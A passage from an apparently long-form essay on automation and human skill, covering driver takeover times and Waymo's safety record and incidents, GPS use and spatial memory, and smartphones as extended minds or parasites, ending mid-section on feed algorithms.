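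She added that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The next generation of operators would not have those skills. Her last irony is that the best automatic systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on operator training.

Airlines can follow that advice by sending pilots to a simulator every few months, but nobody does this for the owner of a car with Level 2 automation. A driver may also have only seconds to work out what is happening, while a plant operator may have minutes.

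A death in Arizona in 2018 closely fits Bainbridge's account. An Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, at night. Uber had put an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and step in if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the employee had failed to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety practices, including its lack of measures against operator complacency.

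### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured how long drivers take to resume control, mostly in simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They were quicker if the situation was urgent or if they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

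The average time drivers take to resume control can be misleading because the slow drivers are the ones in danger. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7.

Drivers who take back the wheel after automated driving may still drive poorly at first. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but made worse decisions and checked their mirrors less. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

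People in a simulator know that something will happen and that it can't hurt them. Real drivers on their fortieth uneventful trip of the year might well do worse. This gives designers a reason to skip Level 3 and remove the driver's role, as Waymo has done.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

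Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel up to June 2026. On its safety website, the company reports that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It also reports a 95% reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

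To get the first number, Waymo counts every injury crash it has reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, and adjusts for unreported crashes, which federal researchers estimate at 32% of injury crashes.

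If the police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, their figure has to be divided by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

The size of the reduction also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly similar in Los Angeles (0.86) and San Francisco (0.67), but the rate it gives for human drivers is 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human rates differ.

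*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) presents the method in a peer-reviewed journal, using the first 56.7 million miles, but the method is still the company's own. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by IIHS, handled unreported crashes differently. The researchers read company reports on 736 crashes of automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and considered whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They judged that only 22% met that test, even counting the doubtful cases. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these crashes, over about 50 million miles. They had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

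Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate for human drivers there. They used a wider area that includes Oakland and did not adjust for unreported crashes. The two methods still gave overall reductions in injury crashes within a percentage point of each other, which is partly luck given how much their human crash rates differ. Even so, it seems unlikely that the whole difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers comes from how the rates were calculated.

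The study also found that about half of the Waymos in those 64 crashes had nobody inside who could be injured. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the period, but this is very little evidence of how safe its cars are, because fatal crashes are rare for human drivers too. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 50 million miles.

Some critics object to comparing driverless cars with human drivers. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Hughes (2026) stresses that the data on driverless cars are hard to sort through. Streetsblog (2026) accepts that Waymo is safer than human drivers but considers that standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues make a similar point, since the human drivers in their comparison include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to outperform,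 but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

### Closed lanes

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo had problems in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

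On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars continued to operate normally on city streets. The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

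Waymo had already tried to fix this. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it recalled more than 3,800 cars (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). It resumed the rides later in the year, and cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven such incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The two November recalls each appear to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The remedy for closed lanes is to keep the cars off freeways for now. The other recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November.

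A similar problem has occurred with school buses. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from driving past buses with flashing red lights. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says the regulator began examining that fix on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update.

According to Waymo, neither the closed lanes nor the school buses led to a collision, so these incidents don't appear in a comparison of injury crashes. They still matter, but they don't prove that the 82% is wrong. In each case people had temporarily changed the usual rules of the road, for instance with cones or an officer's raised hand. Most human drivers understand a raised hand, although human drivers cause far more injuries per mile.

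### The power cut and the remote staff

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and stayed there, blocking streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

The cars had power, and their software was designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for staff to confirm its assessment of the situation. With so many lights out at once, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would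 change them and give the cars information about power cuts.

The remote staff advise the cars but don't drive them. In Waymo's 2024 description of the job, a car that meets something ambiguous can send a question to a person, who looks at the camera images and might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion. Staff mostly see what the software has flagged and don't watch every trip, so they can't be relied on to catch a situation that it has misread with confidence, such as a closed lane it has classified as open.

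Outsiders can't easily check how much this help matters. Teoh and colleagues complain that federal crash data put remote driving, in which a person operates the controls, in the same category as remote assistance, in which a person gives advice.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" points out that automating a job leaves people with the tasks that designers couldn't automate. This is now true of the remote staff who support driverless taxis. They get the unusual cases the software can't settle and have to judge them from pictures of a street they aren't on. During a power cut, they also get a great many of these cases at once.

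### What a driverless car changes

People gave up control of vehicles long before Waymo. Train passengers don't control the brakes, and many drivers already let satellite navigation choose their route. But unlike a driverless taxi, the train has a driver, who can see a fallen tree and shares the passengers' risk in a crash.

Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without drivers since 1985. This is possible because the trains have their own track, away from cars and pedestrians, where they meet few unexpected obstacles. Lifts work on the same principle. Waymo's cars share ordinary streets with cyclists, roadworks and police officers, and nobody in the car is responsible for responding to them. Earlier machines had run without a driver or on open streets, but no earlier public transport had done both. Remote staff make this difference somewhat less clear, though they usually help only after the car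 sends a request.

The cars also share their software, so if it misreads traffic cones, the mistake could be present in all 4,488 Waymos, whereas a human driver's misreading affects only one car. Waymo can correct every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers, but many cars can also fail together. In the San Francisco power cut, human drivers each decided for themselves what to do at dark junctions, and some surely decided badly, but the Waymos that needed help all depended on the same group of people.

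A passenger in a driverless taxi can ask the car to pull over but can't take the wheel. For now, giving up the service is easy. When freeway rides stopped in November 2026, passengers could take a slower route or find a car with a driver. Giving it up would be harder in a city where most people had never learned to drive and few human taxi drivers were left.

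## Satellite navigation and the sense of direction

A driver who follows satellite navigation still steers and brakes but no longer decides where to turn. Many walkers and cyclists leave the same decision to their phones. Researchers have been asking for nearly twenty years whether this makes people worse at finding their own way.

### From satellite signal to instruction

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an American network of navigation satellites, though people often use the name for the apps too. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A phone calculates its distance from a satellite using the signal's travel time, since the signal covers about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. Three satellites would be enough to fix the phone's position if its clock were perfect, but it needs a fourth to correct the clock's error.

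The app then matches this position to a road on its map, which is stored as a network of junctions joined by stretches of road. Each stretch has an estimated travel time, which companies such as Google update using the speeds of other phones on the same road. To find the quickest route, the software can work outwards from the start, always extending the search from the junction it can reach soonest among those not yet searched, until it reaches the destination. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published this method in 1959, and modern apps use faster versions of it. The app turns the route into instructions and calculates a new route if the driver misses a turning.

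Machine learning came later and mainly improved travel time estimates. Google Maps, for instance, uses a neural network developed with DeepMind to predict traffic along a route. These predictions may change which road the app picks, but the driver gets the same kind of instructions that a dashboard device gave in 2005.

People navigating unaided have to work out where they are, remember or guess how the streets connect, and choose between routes. They also watch for landmarks, notice when they have gone wrong, and plan a way back. With turn-by-turn directions, they mostly just match each instruction to the street in front of them.

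### Krakauer's two kinds of tool

In his Nautilus article *Will A.I. Harm Us?*, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, divides thinking tools into two kinds. People who use complementary tools learn skills they can use without them. A cartographer can memorise a map, and an abacus expert can calculate on an imagined abacus. Competitive tools, such as the calculator and satellite navigation, help only while people have them. Without them, Krakauer writes, "we are no better than when we started".

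Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a competitive tool also damages people's ability to do the task without it. Classifying satellite navigation as competitive in this sense requires evidence that people get worse at finding their way without it, not just that they learn nothing from using it.

Neither definition separates AI from earlier machines. A 1975 pocket calculator is competitive but contains no AI, and Krakauer puts language models in both classes, depending on whether people work through the answers or simply accept them. He gives the most weight to transparency, the share of a tool's workings that a user can rebuild in their head. A map shows how the streets connect, but satellite navigation gives only the result of its calculation.

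He turns this into a model with two quantities that run from 0 to 1: a person's unaided skill *c*, and their reliance *x*, the share of steps they hand to the tool. Skill changes according to this equation:

change in *c* = *r*(1 − *x*)(*τ* − *c*) − *μxc*

The first term represents practice, which moves skill towards a ceiling *τ* set by the tool's transparency. The second represents the skill lost by handing steps over to the tool. Krakauer sets *r* at 1 and *μ* at 1.2, and gives maps a ceiling of 0.93 and satellite navigation a ceiling of 0.25. Someone who always hands over half the steps would then settle at a skill of about 0.42 with a map and 0.11 with satellite navigation.

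In the full model, reliance also rises when the tool is easily available and skill has dropped below a threshold. As a result, a well-trained person keeps their skill until availability passes about 0.87, but once they have lost it, availability has to fall to about 0.38 before the skill recovers. Two people with the same app could therefore end up with very different abilities, depending on whether they learned to navigate before they got it.

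The prediction is interesting, but it depends heavily on the ceilings, which are Krakauer's own estimates. Suppose an expert with a skill of 0.9 has satellite navigation in the car but ignores it and makes every decision herself. Her reliance is zero, but under the equation her skill still falls towards 0.25. Krakauer says that the model covers only people who always work with the tool, and in the relevant simulation he caps their starting skill at the tool's ceiling. He has therefore partly assumed his conclusion that satellite navigation erodes even an expert's skill.

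John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, criticised the original distinction in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He suspects that tools lie on a spectrum, and points out that a pen and notepad fit neither class, because he thinks much better with them but they don't do his thinking for him. Danaher also discusses an objection from the novelist R. Scott Bakker that every tool involves trade-offs, so we can't judge a tool bad just because it is "competitive". People who stop memorising routes may put that attention to better use. Danaher accepts some of this, but he doesn't think past successes such as writing guarantee that the next trade-off will be good.

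### Do the apps cause the loss?

People who use GPS a lot tend to know less about their surroundings. This could be because GPS has weakened their sense of direction, or because poor navigators use GPS more. Both could be true, with each making the other worse.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) is the best-known evidence for a loss. The researchers tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two virtual mazes. In one, twelve paths led outwards from a central platform, with landmarks in the distance. People saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair had an object at the end. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that an object was just to the right of the pyramids could still find it, while someone who had learned to go left on seeing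 the pyramids often went wrong.

Drivers with more hours of GPS use over their lives did worse on five of eleven measures, including drawing a map of the maze and noticing landmarks. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS experience accounted for roughly 4 to 7% of the variation in those five scores. The other six measures showed no clear link.

Thirteen of the 50 came back about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at map drawing (a correlation of −0.52) and on the second round of re-paired paths (−0.68). Both correlations are large but very uncertain because so few people were retested. The plausible range for the second correlation is −0.91 to −0.10. Eight of the eleven measures showed no clear link with hours of GPS use.

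Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS probably caused the decline, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower than other people did. If they had been using GPS to compensate for a weakness, they would probably have known about it. But in the same study, these self-ratings had no relation to results in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on the re-paired paths. Someone who pays little attention to their surroundings might like GPS and do badly in a maze without ever feeling lost. Dahmani and Bohbot themselves warn against drawing strong conclusions from the follow-up, but Krakauer cites it among his evidence that opaque tools destroy skill, and grades the support for that claim as strong.

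Larger studies since then have found a link but have not settled the cause. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, surveyed 249 people and tested 61 of them on learning the layout of a virtual campus. People who felt more dependent on GPS learned the layout less well (−0.34). Those who said they used turn-by-turn directions more often also did worse, but this link was weaker (−0.23) and could have been chance. Using GPS to plan a route beforehand had no link with performance. People may feel dependent partly because they know they get lost easily. They also said they used GPS less in places they knew, and used it most for traffic and arrival times, which local knowledge doesn't provide.

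*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviews 23 studies, 18 of which could be combined statistically. GPS use had a small negative correlation with knowledge of the environment (−0.18) and with self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). For wayfinding, or getting to places, the estimate was 0.07, with a range that included anything from a moderate harm to a moderate benefit. The reviewers rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

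All five correlational studies of environmental knowledge in the review found that GPS users knew less. The six experiments, which are better at separating the effect of GPS from differences in who chooses to use it, had mixed results. Two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they learned more on at least one measure, and two found no difference. One of the experiments that found more learning let people keep using GPS during the test, so it is weak evidence of what they had learned. Even the experiments that found less learning mostly measured what people failed to learn on one trip, not whether they had lost an ability.

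To show a loss, researchers would ideally assign people at random to use GPS or go without it for a long time, then test everyone unaided. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) came fairly close in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. For three months, 17 people navigated with GPS in smart glasses while 16 others walked without GPS. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ in how well they found their way around a virtual city. However, the researchers assigned people partly by their willingness to wear the glasses, and the users averaged only about 15 hours of walking or cycling with them on. The result can't rule out an effect of ten years of daily use.

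*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) also provides some evidence for selection. Of the cognitive abilities it measured, only source memory (memory for the context in which one learned something) varied with how people used GPS. People who kept GPS as a backup in case they forgot a route scored worse than non-users, but those who used it even for everyday trips to familiar places scored about as well as non-users. This is hard to explain if GPS harms memory, and easier if people with worse memories want a backup.

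The way people use GPS may also matter, since an app can serve as a map as well as give directions. *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) found that people who used GPS to orient themselves scored higher on a map task, although they also felt more dependent on GPS.

### What happens in the brain

Brain studies have concentrated on the hippocampus, which people need to form memories and learn the layout of places. In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) taught 24 people their way around Soho in London and scanned their brains the next day as they watched films of journeys through its streets. In half the films, participants had to choose the way at each junction, while in the rest the experimenters told them which button to press.

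When people were choosing their own route, activity in the back of the right hippocampus tended to be higher as they entered a street with more connections than the last one, and lower if the new street had fewer. There was no clear pattern like this when they were following instructions. This supports the idea that people following directions stop considering the alternatives. The same people's brains responded normally as soon as they had to navigate again, so the finding doesn't show lasting harm.

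London taxi drivers have to learn about 25,000 streets to get a licence, which usually takes three or four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 trainees at the start and retested 59 of them at the end, along with a comparison group of 31 other men. The back of the hippocampus had grown in the 39 trainees who qualified, but not in the 20 who failed or in the comparison group. The groups had looked alike at the start, so the successful trainees probably did not begin with a larger hippocampus. They had also trained for about twice as many hours a week as those who failed.

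Studies of taxi drivers don't show that GPS shrinks the brain, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that it does. Training may build up the brain as it builds an athlete's muscles, but that doesn't mean the brain shrinks in people who never train. The closest evidence of a reversal comes from earlier work on retired taxi drivers, whose brains and memory showed the opposite pattern, and Woollett and Maguire treat that only as a hint. Navigational skill also came with weaker memory of other kinds. Newly qualified drivers were worse than the comparison group at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour, and in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), experienced drivers were worse at learning pairs of words. These results give some support to Bakker's point about trade-offs.

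### When everyone gets the same short cut

A navigation app also affects people who don't use it. Suppose 2,000 drivers want to cross a town at rush hour. The main road takes 20 minutes however many cars are on it. A back street takes 10 minutes when empty, plus a minute for every 100 cars on it.

If only 500 drivers know about the back street, it takes them 15 minutes and they each save five. If an app shows it to everybody, drivers keep switching to it until 1,000 cars are using it and it takes 20 minutes, the same as the main road. Nobody saves any time, and the people who live there have twice as much traffic. The app could save the most time overall by sending only 500 cars that way, but it would have to give the other 1,500 drivers a slower route than the best one available. Real main roads speed up a little when cars leave them, so drivers would usually gain something, but giving each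 driver the fastest route would still not minimize total travel time.

When the roads to the George Washington Bridge were busy, navigation apps sent commuters through the residential streets of Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the bridge. In January 2018 the town closed about 60 of those streets to non-residents during the morning and evening rush hours, with fines of $200. A judge later struck down the original rules.

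Local drivers have always known short cuts, but as more drivers got the same advice from an app at the same moment, side streets began to work as main roads. This looks like a threshold effect, and it requires only live traffic data and many users, not machine learning. The app serves the driver's interests quite well here, but residents have no say in the route.

### When the service fails

While the service works, there is little sign that losing the skill harms people much. Miola and colleagues reviewed eight experiments on navigating with GPS in use, and in six of them people found their way better with GPS than with the alternative. The 2025 study of older drivers links GPS help with getting about more by car, which matters because some people fare badly after they stop driving. Some people enjoy knowing their way around and would miss it, but they can turn the directions off. Dahmani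 and Bohbot raise the possibility that heavy GPS use affects the health of the hippocampus, though they did not scan anyone's brain.

When GPS fails, most people in a city suffer little harm. They can read the signs or ask someone, and they might arrive late. The danger is much greater for the Inuit of northern Canada, who have traditionally navigated by the wind, the shapes of snowdrifts and the stars. Dahmani and Bohbot cite research on what happens when GPS replaces this knowledge. The device gives the most direct route, whether or not it is safe, and if it breaks down, a traveller who relied on it too heavily can die. Like air conditioning in Phoenix and Atlanta, GPS can be a convenience in one place and close to a necessity in another.

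Most of this harm falls on the person who is lost, and almost none on the company that made the app. An experienced Inuit traveller who takes up GPS late in life can still fall back on older methods, at least for a while. A young traveller who starts with GPS may never learn those methods, and can't easily do so once the people who could teach them have died.

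## The smartphone: part of the mind or parasite

Many people use a smartphone for satellite navigation and banking, and to keep their messages, photographs and calendar. In the United States, 91% of adults own one, up from 35% in 2011, according to the polling organisation Pew Research Center. The 16% of adults who have a smartphone but no broadband at home probably depend on it most. Worldwide, 4.8 billion people use mobile internet on their own device and more than 3.4 billion don't, according to GSMA (2026), the mobile industry's trade body.

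*About half of Americans say they spend too much time on their smartphone* (Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 9,750 American adults. Of these, 26% said they used their phones "almost constantly", and another 60% said several times a day. Among adults under 30, 42% said almost constantly.

Some philosophers account for this closeness by saying that parts of a phone can be parts of its owner's mind, while others say that the phone, or something on it, is a parasite.

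### What a phone is in law

In 2014 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a phone is like the other things people carry in their pockets. Police in San Diego had stopped David Riley in 2009 for driving with expired registration tags, and arrested him after finding guns in his car. They searched his smartphone without a warrant and found photographs of him beside a car that they suspected had been involved in a shooting. In a second case, which the court decided together with Riley's, police in Boston had used the call log on a flip phone to find a suspected drug dealer's flat.

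American police can normally search whatever an arrested person is carrying, because the person might reach for a weapon or destroy evidence. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court found that neither reason justifies searching a phone's data. Data can't injure an officer, and police who fear that somebody will wipe a phone remotely can switch it off or put it in a bag that blocks radio signals. The court therefore unanimously required police to get a warrant first, except in emergencies.

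Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". The government had argued that searching a phone's data was no different from searching a wallet. Roberts replied that this was like saying a ride on horseback is no different from a flight to the moon because both get a person from one place to another. He said that phones differ from other objects in "both a quantitative and a qualitative sense", as quoted by the legal news site Above the Law.

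This is a good threshold argument, based on the growth in how much information a person carries. People did not use to carry every letter they had received and every photograph they had taken, so a search of their pockets could not reveal most of their private life. But the ruling still treats a phone as a possession with unusually sensitive contents, and its reasoning does not depend on the joke about anatomy.

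### Tetris and Otto's notebook

*The extended mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, claimed that thinking can take place partly outside the head. A footnote says their names are listed in order of how strongly they believed this.

"The Extended Mind" begins with three people who have to judge whether shapes on a screen will fit into gaps, as in the computer game Tetris. The first person rotates each shape in her mind. The second can do that or press a button to rotate the shape on the screen. The third lives in the future and has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does.

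Most people would accept that someone using the implant is thinking. But the button sets off the same kind of computation, and the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers argue that we can't use that difference alone to show that using the button isn't thinking, because whether the skull matters is what's in dispute.

The second case is an ordinary game of Tetris. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape by 90 degrees on screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button, and that doing it mentally takes about one second. They found that players often rotate a shape to work out whether it fits, as well as to position it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that pressing the button can be part of the player's thinking.

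Their general rule, which became known as the parity principle, is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call part of thinking had it happened inside the head. The outside process doesn't have to resemble anything in a brain. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, adds the example of a Martian born with the rotating machinery in its head, whose rotations nobody would hesitate to call mental.

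One might object, however, that a mind has to be portable, and a Tetris player can't take the machine everywhere. Clark and Chalmers reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when the person needs it. Their second example illustrates this and extends the argument from thinking to beliefs.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the written address serves the same function for him as a stored memory does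 for her.

The obvious reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the address itself when he read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He points out that we could also describe Inga as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because she uses her memory without forming beliefs about it. Clark says Otto uses his notebook in the same way.

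### Four conditions, applied to a phone

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook that make a convincing case for counting it as part of his mind. They don't think this is true of every useful object.

The first is constancy. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it has relevant information. Phone owners carry their phones almost all the time, but they don't consult everything on them equally. Most would look up a friend's number, but few would check an old note before giving an opinion on its subject. Chalmers thought his own phone partly qualified. Quoted in an essay published by IEET, he says his iPhone had "already taken over some" of his brain's functions. He used it to store phone numbers and a list of his favourite dishes at a local restaurant.

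The information also has to be easy to get at. A phone generally meets this condition, and an occasional flat battery doesn't matter much, since Inga's memory is also unavailable while she is asleep. But a document stored only on a company's servers is available only while the service works and the owner can log in, so it is less reliably available than a notebook in a pocket.

Third, Otto automatically trusts what he reads in the notebook. People trust their contact lists in this way, but they should be more careful with search results. Clark says mobile access to Google fails this test. Oddly, this condition means that the less critically someone reads the internet, the better it qualifies as part of their mind. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail on several counts unless a person was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting".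 That description fits many more people now. In New Philosopher's *Superhero of the mind*, Chalmers suggests that the thesis may be becoming "truer for all of us in everyday life".

Finally, Otto consciously accepted each piece of information in the past, and wrote it down because he had accepted it. A contact or shopping list that someone typed in meets this condition, but a suggested post from a stranger doesn't. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require it, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. Without this condition, though, someone who trusts the web and can easily access it might already believe the contents of many web pages they have never opened, which is hard to accept.

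A phone may therefore count as part of the mind for some functions and not for others. The functions most like a notebook's are the best candidates, but they account for only some of the time people spend on their phones. Bruineberg and Fabry point out in *Extended mind-wandering* that philosophers have focused on how digital devices help with particular tasks, such as remembering or navigating, though a good deal of everyday phone use isn't related to any task. Unlike Otto with his notebook, someone who opens a phone to find an address may still be using it forty minutes later.

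### Coupled to a mind, or part of it

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, persistent critics of the thesis, think that Clark and Chalmers confuse being coupled to a thought process with being part of it. Otto's notebook and his thinking may affect each other without the notebook being part of his thinking. In their example, a thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms. The strip is connected to a heater, which warms the room and so bends the strip, but the whole room doesn't bend. Similarly, they say, a pencil doesn't think that two and two make four just because it is coupled to a mathematician.

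Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* (2010) that no single neuron thinks that two and two make four either, so a part of a thinking system does not need to think by itself. In his account, coupling the notebook to its user matters because it makes the notebook part of a larger process, and that whole process counts as remembering.

This answers the joke about the pencil but leaves open which larger processes count as thinking. A person in Phoenix and an air conditioner also affect each other, and most people would be worse at arithmetic in July without it. Clark and Chalmers can exclude the air conditioner because cooling a room would not be thinking even if it happened inside someone's head. But that requires a reasonably clear idea of what thinking is, and Adams and Aizawa challenge them on this point next.

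Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa proposed two marks of real thinking in 2001. One is that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while ink on a page means something only because people have agreed on what the letters stand for. Andy Clark doubts that the distinction is clear. Even if it is, he says, thinking can include symbols that depend on convention. For example, someone can solve a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles, whose overlap stands by convention for what two groups have in common.

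The other mark is that thinking follows its own scientific regularities. For example, people who hear a list tend to remember the first and last items best, but a notebook shows no such pattern. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any interesting laws would cover brains, notebooks and photo albums together. Clark answers that processes inside the brain also vary widely, and that researchers should find out whether a common science is possible rather than rule it out in advance.

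The debate is unresolved, and part of it is about how to use the word "belief". Clark and Chalmers say they are arguing about how people *ought* to use it. Both sides could agree about what Otto could no longer do if he lost his notebook.

The choice of word could still have practical consequences. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) argues that whether phones and laptops are parts of us could greatly affect how we design and legally protect them. If they are, the San Diego police who searched Riley's phone did something closer to reading his mind than to emptying his pockets.

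### From partner to parasite

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks think the comparison between a phone and Otto's notebook fails because the notebook has no advertisers. In *The six-legged smart phone*, an Open Forum summary of their 2025 journal article, they argue that people and smartphones began as mutualists, with the phone helping its owner to keep in touch, find the way and look things up. Then the most popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. Users give up their attention and personal data, and the companies use the data to hold their attention for longer. Brown and Brooks list lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders among the harms.

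The journal article is more moderate than its publicity. Downes (2025) quotes its description of phones as "symbiotic partners" whose activity partly reflects the goals of the companies behind them, and notes that such partners can bring benefits as well as harms. Brown also told ANU Reporter, a magazine of the Australian National University, that phones have greatly helped people with disabilities or diabetes.

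Brown and Brooks compare phones to the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small fish on the Great Barrier Reef that eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish. Sometimes a wrasse cheats by biting the larger fish instead. The larger fish may then chase it away or stop visiting, which helps deter cheating. Brown and Brooks draw two conditions from cases like this: the host must be able to detect exploitation, and it must be able to respond, usually by withdrawing whatever the other partner wants.

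### Who the parasite would be

A head louse is a parasite because it feeds on human blood to survive and reproduce. A phone doesn't reproduce or gain anything from its owner's attention, so the phone itself can't be the parasite.

Apps are slightly better candidates for parasites than the phone itself. Their developers often show two versions of a feature to different groups of users and keep the one that people use more. After many rounds, an app can become very good at holding attention without anyone having planned the result in detail. This resembles natural selection, except that developers choose what to select for and could choose something other than use.

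It is the company that gains. Brown also narrows the charge in ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), saying that "more precisely, some of the apps" serve companies over users. Companies also differ in their incentives, because a manufacturer earns most of its money from a phone when it sells it, whereas a social media company that runs advertisements earns more for every extra minute of use. Calling the whole phone a parasite hides the fact that it can carry both a maps app that mostly helps its owner and a video app that mostly wastes their time.

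It is also unclear whether phones leave users worse off overall. In a survey by Bishop and colleagues, Americans had mixed views on how phones affect them.

| | Helps | Hurts |
|---|---|---|
| How informed they are | 73% | 3% |
| How connected they feel to others | 51% | 12% |
| How productive they are | 30% | 34% |
| Their mood | 18% | 22% |
| How much sleep they get | 5% | 41% |

The survey asked about phones in general, and people may be wrong about how phones affect them. If their answers are accurate, they are hard to reconcile with the view that the phone is simply a parasite. The relationship looks more like the one between the fig and its wasp, in which both sides benefit but their interests still conflict.

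### Feeds that learn

Much of Brown and Brooks's case rests on feeds, the endless lists of posts or videos in social media apps. Early feeds mostly showed the newest posts first. Most large feeds now use machine learning to predict how each user will respond to each post, score the posts based on those predictions, and put the highest-scoring ones at the top.

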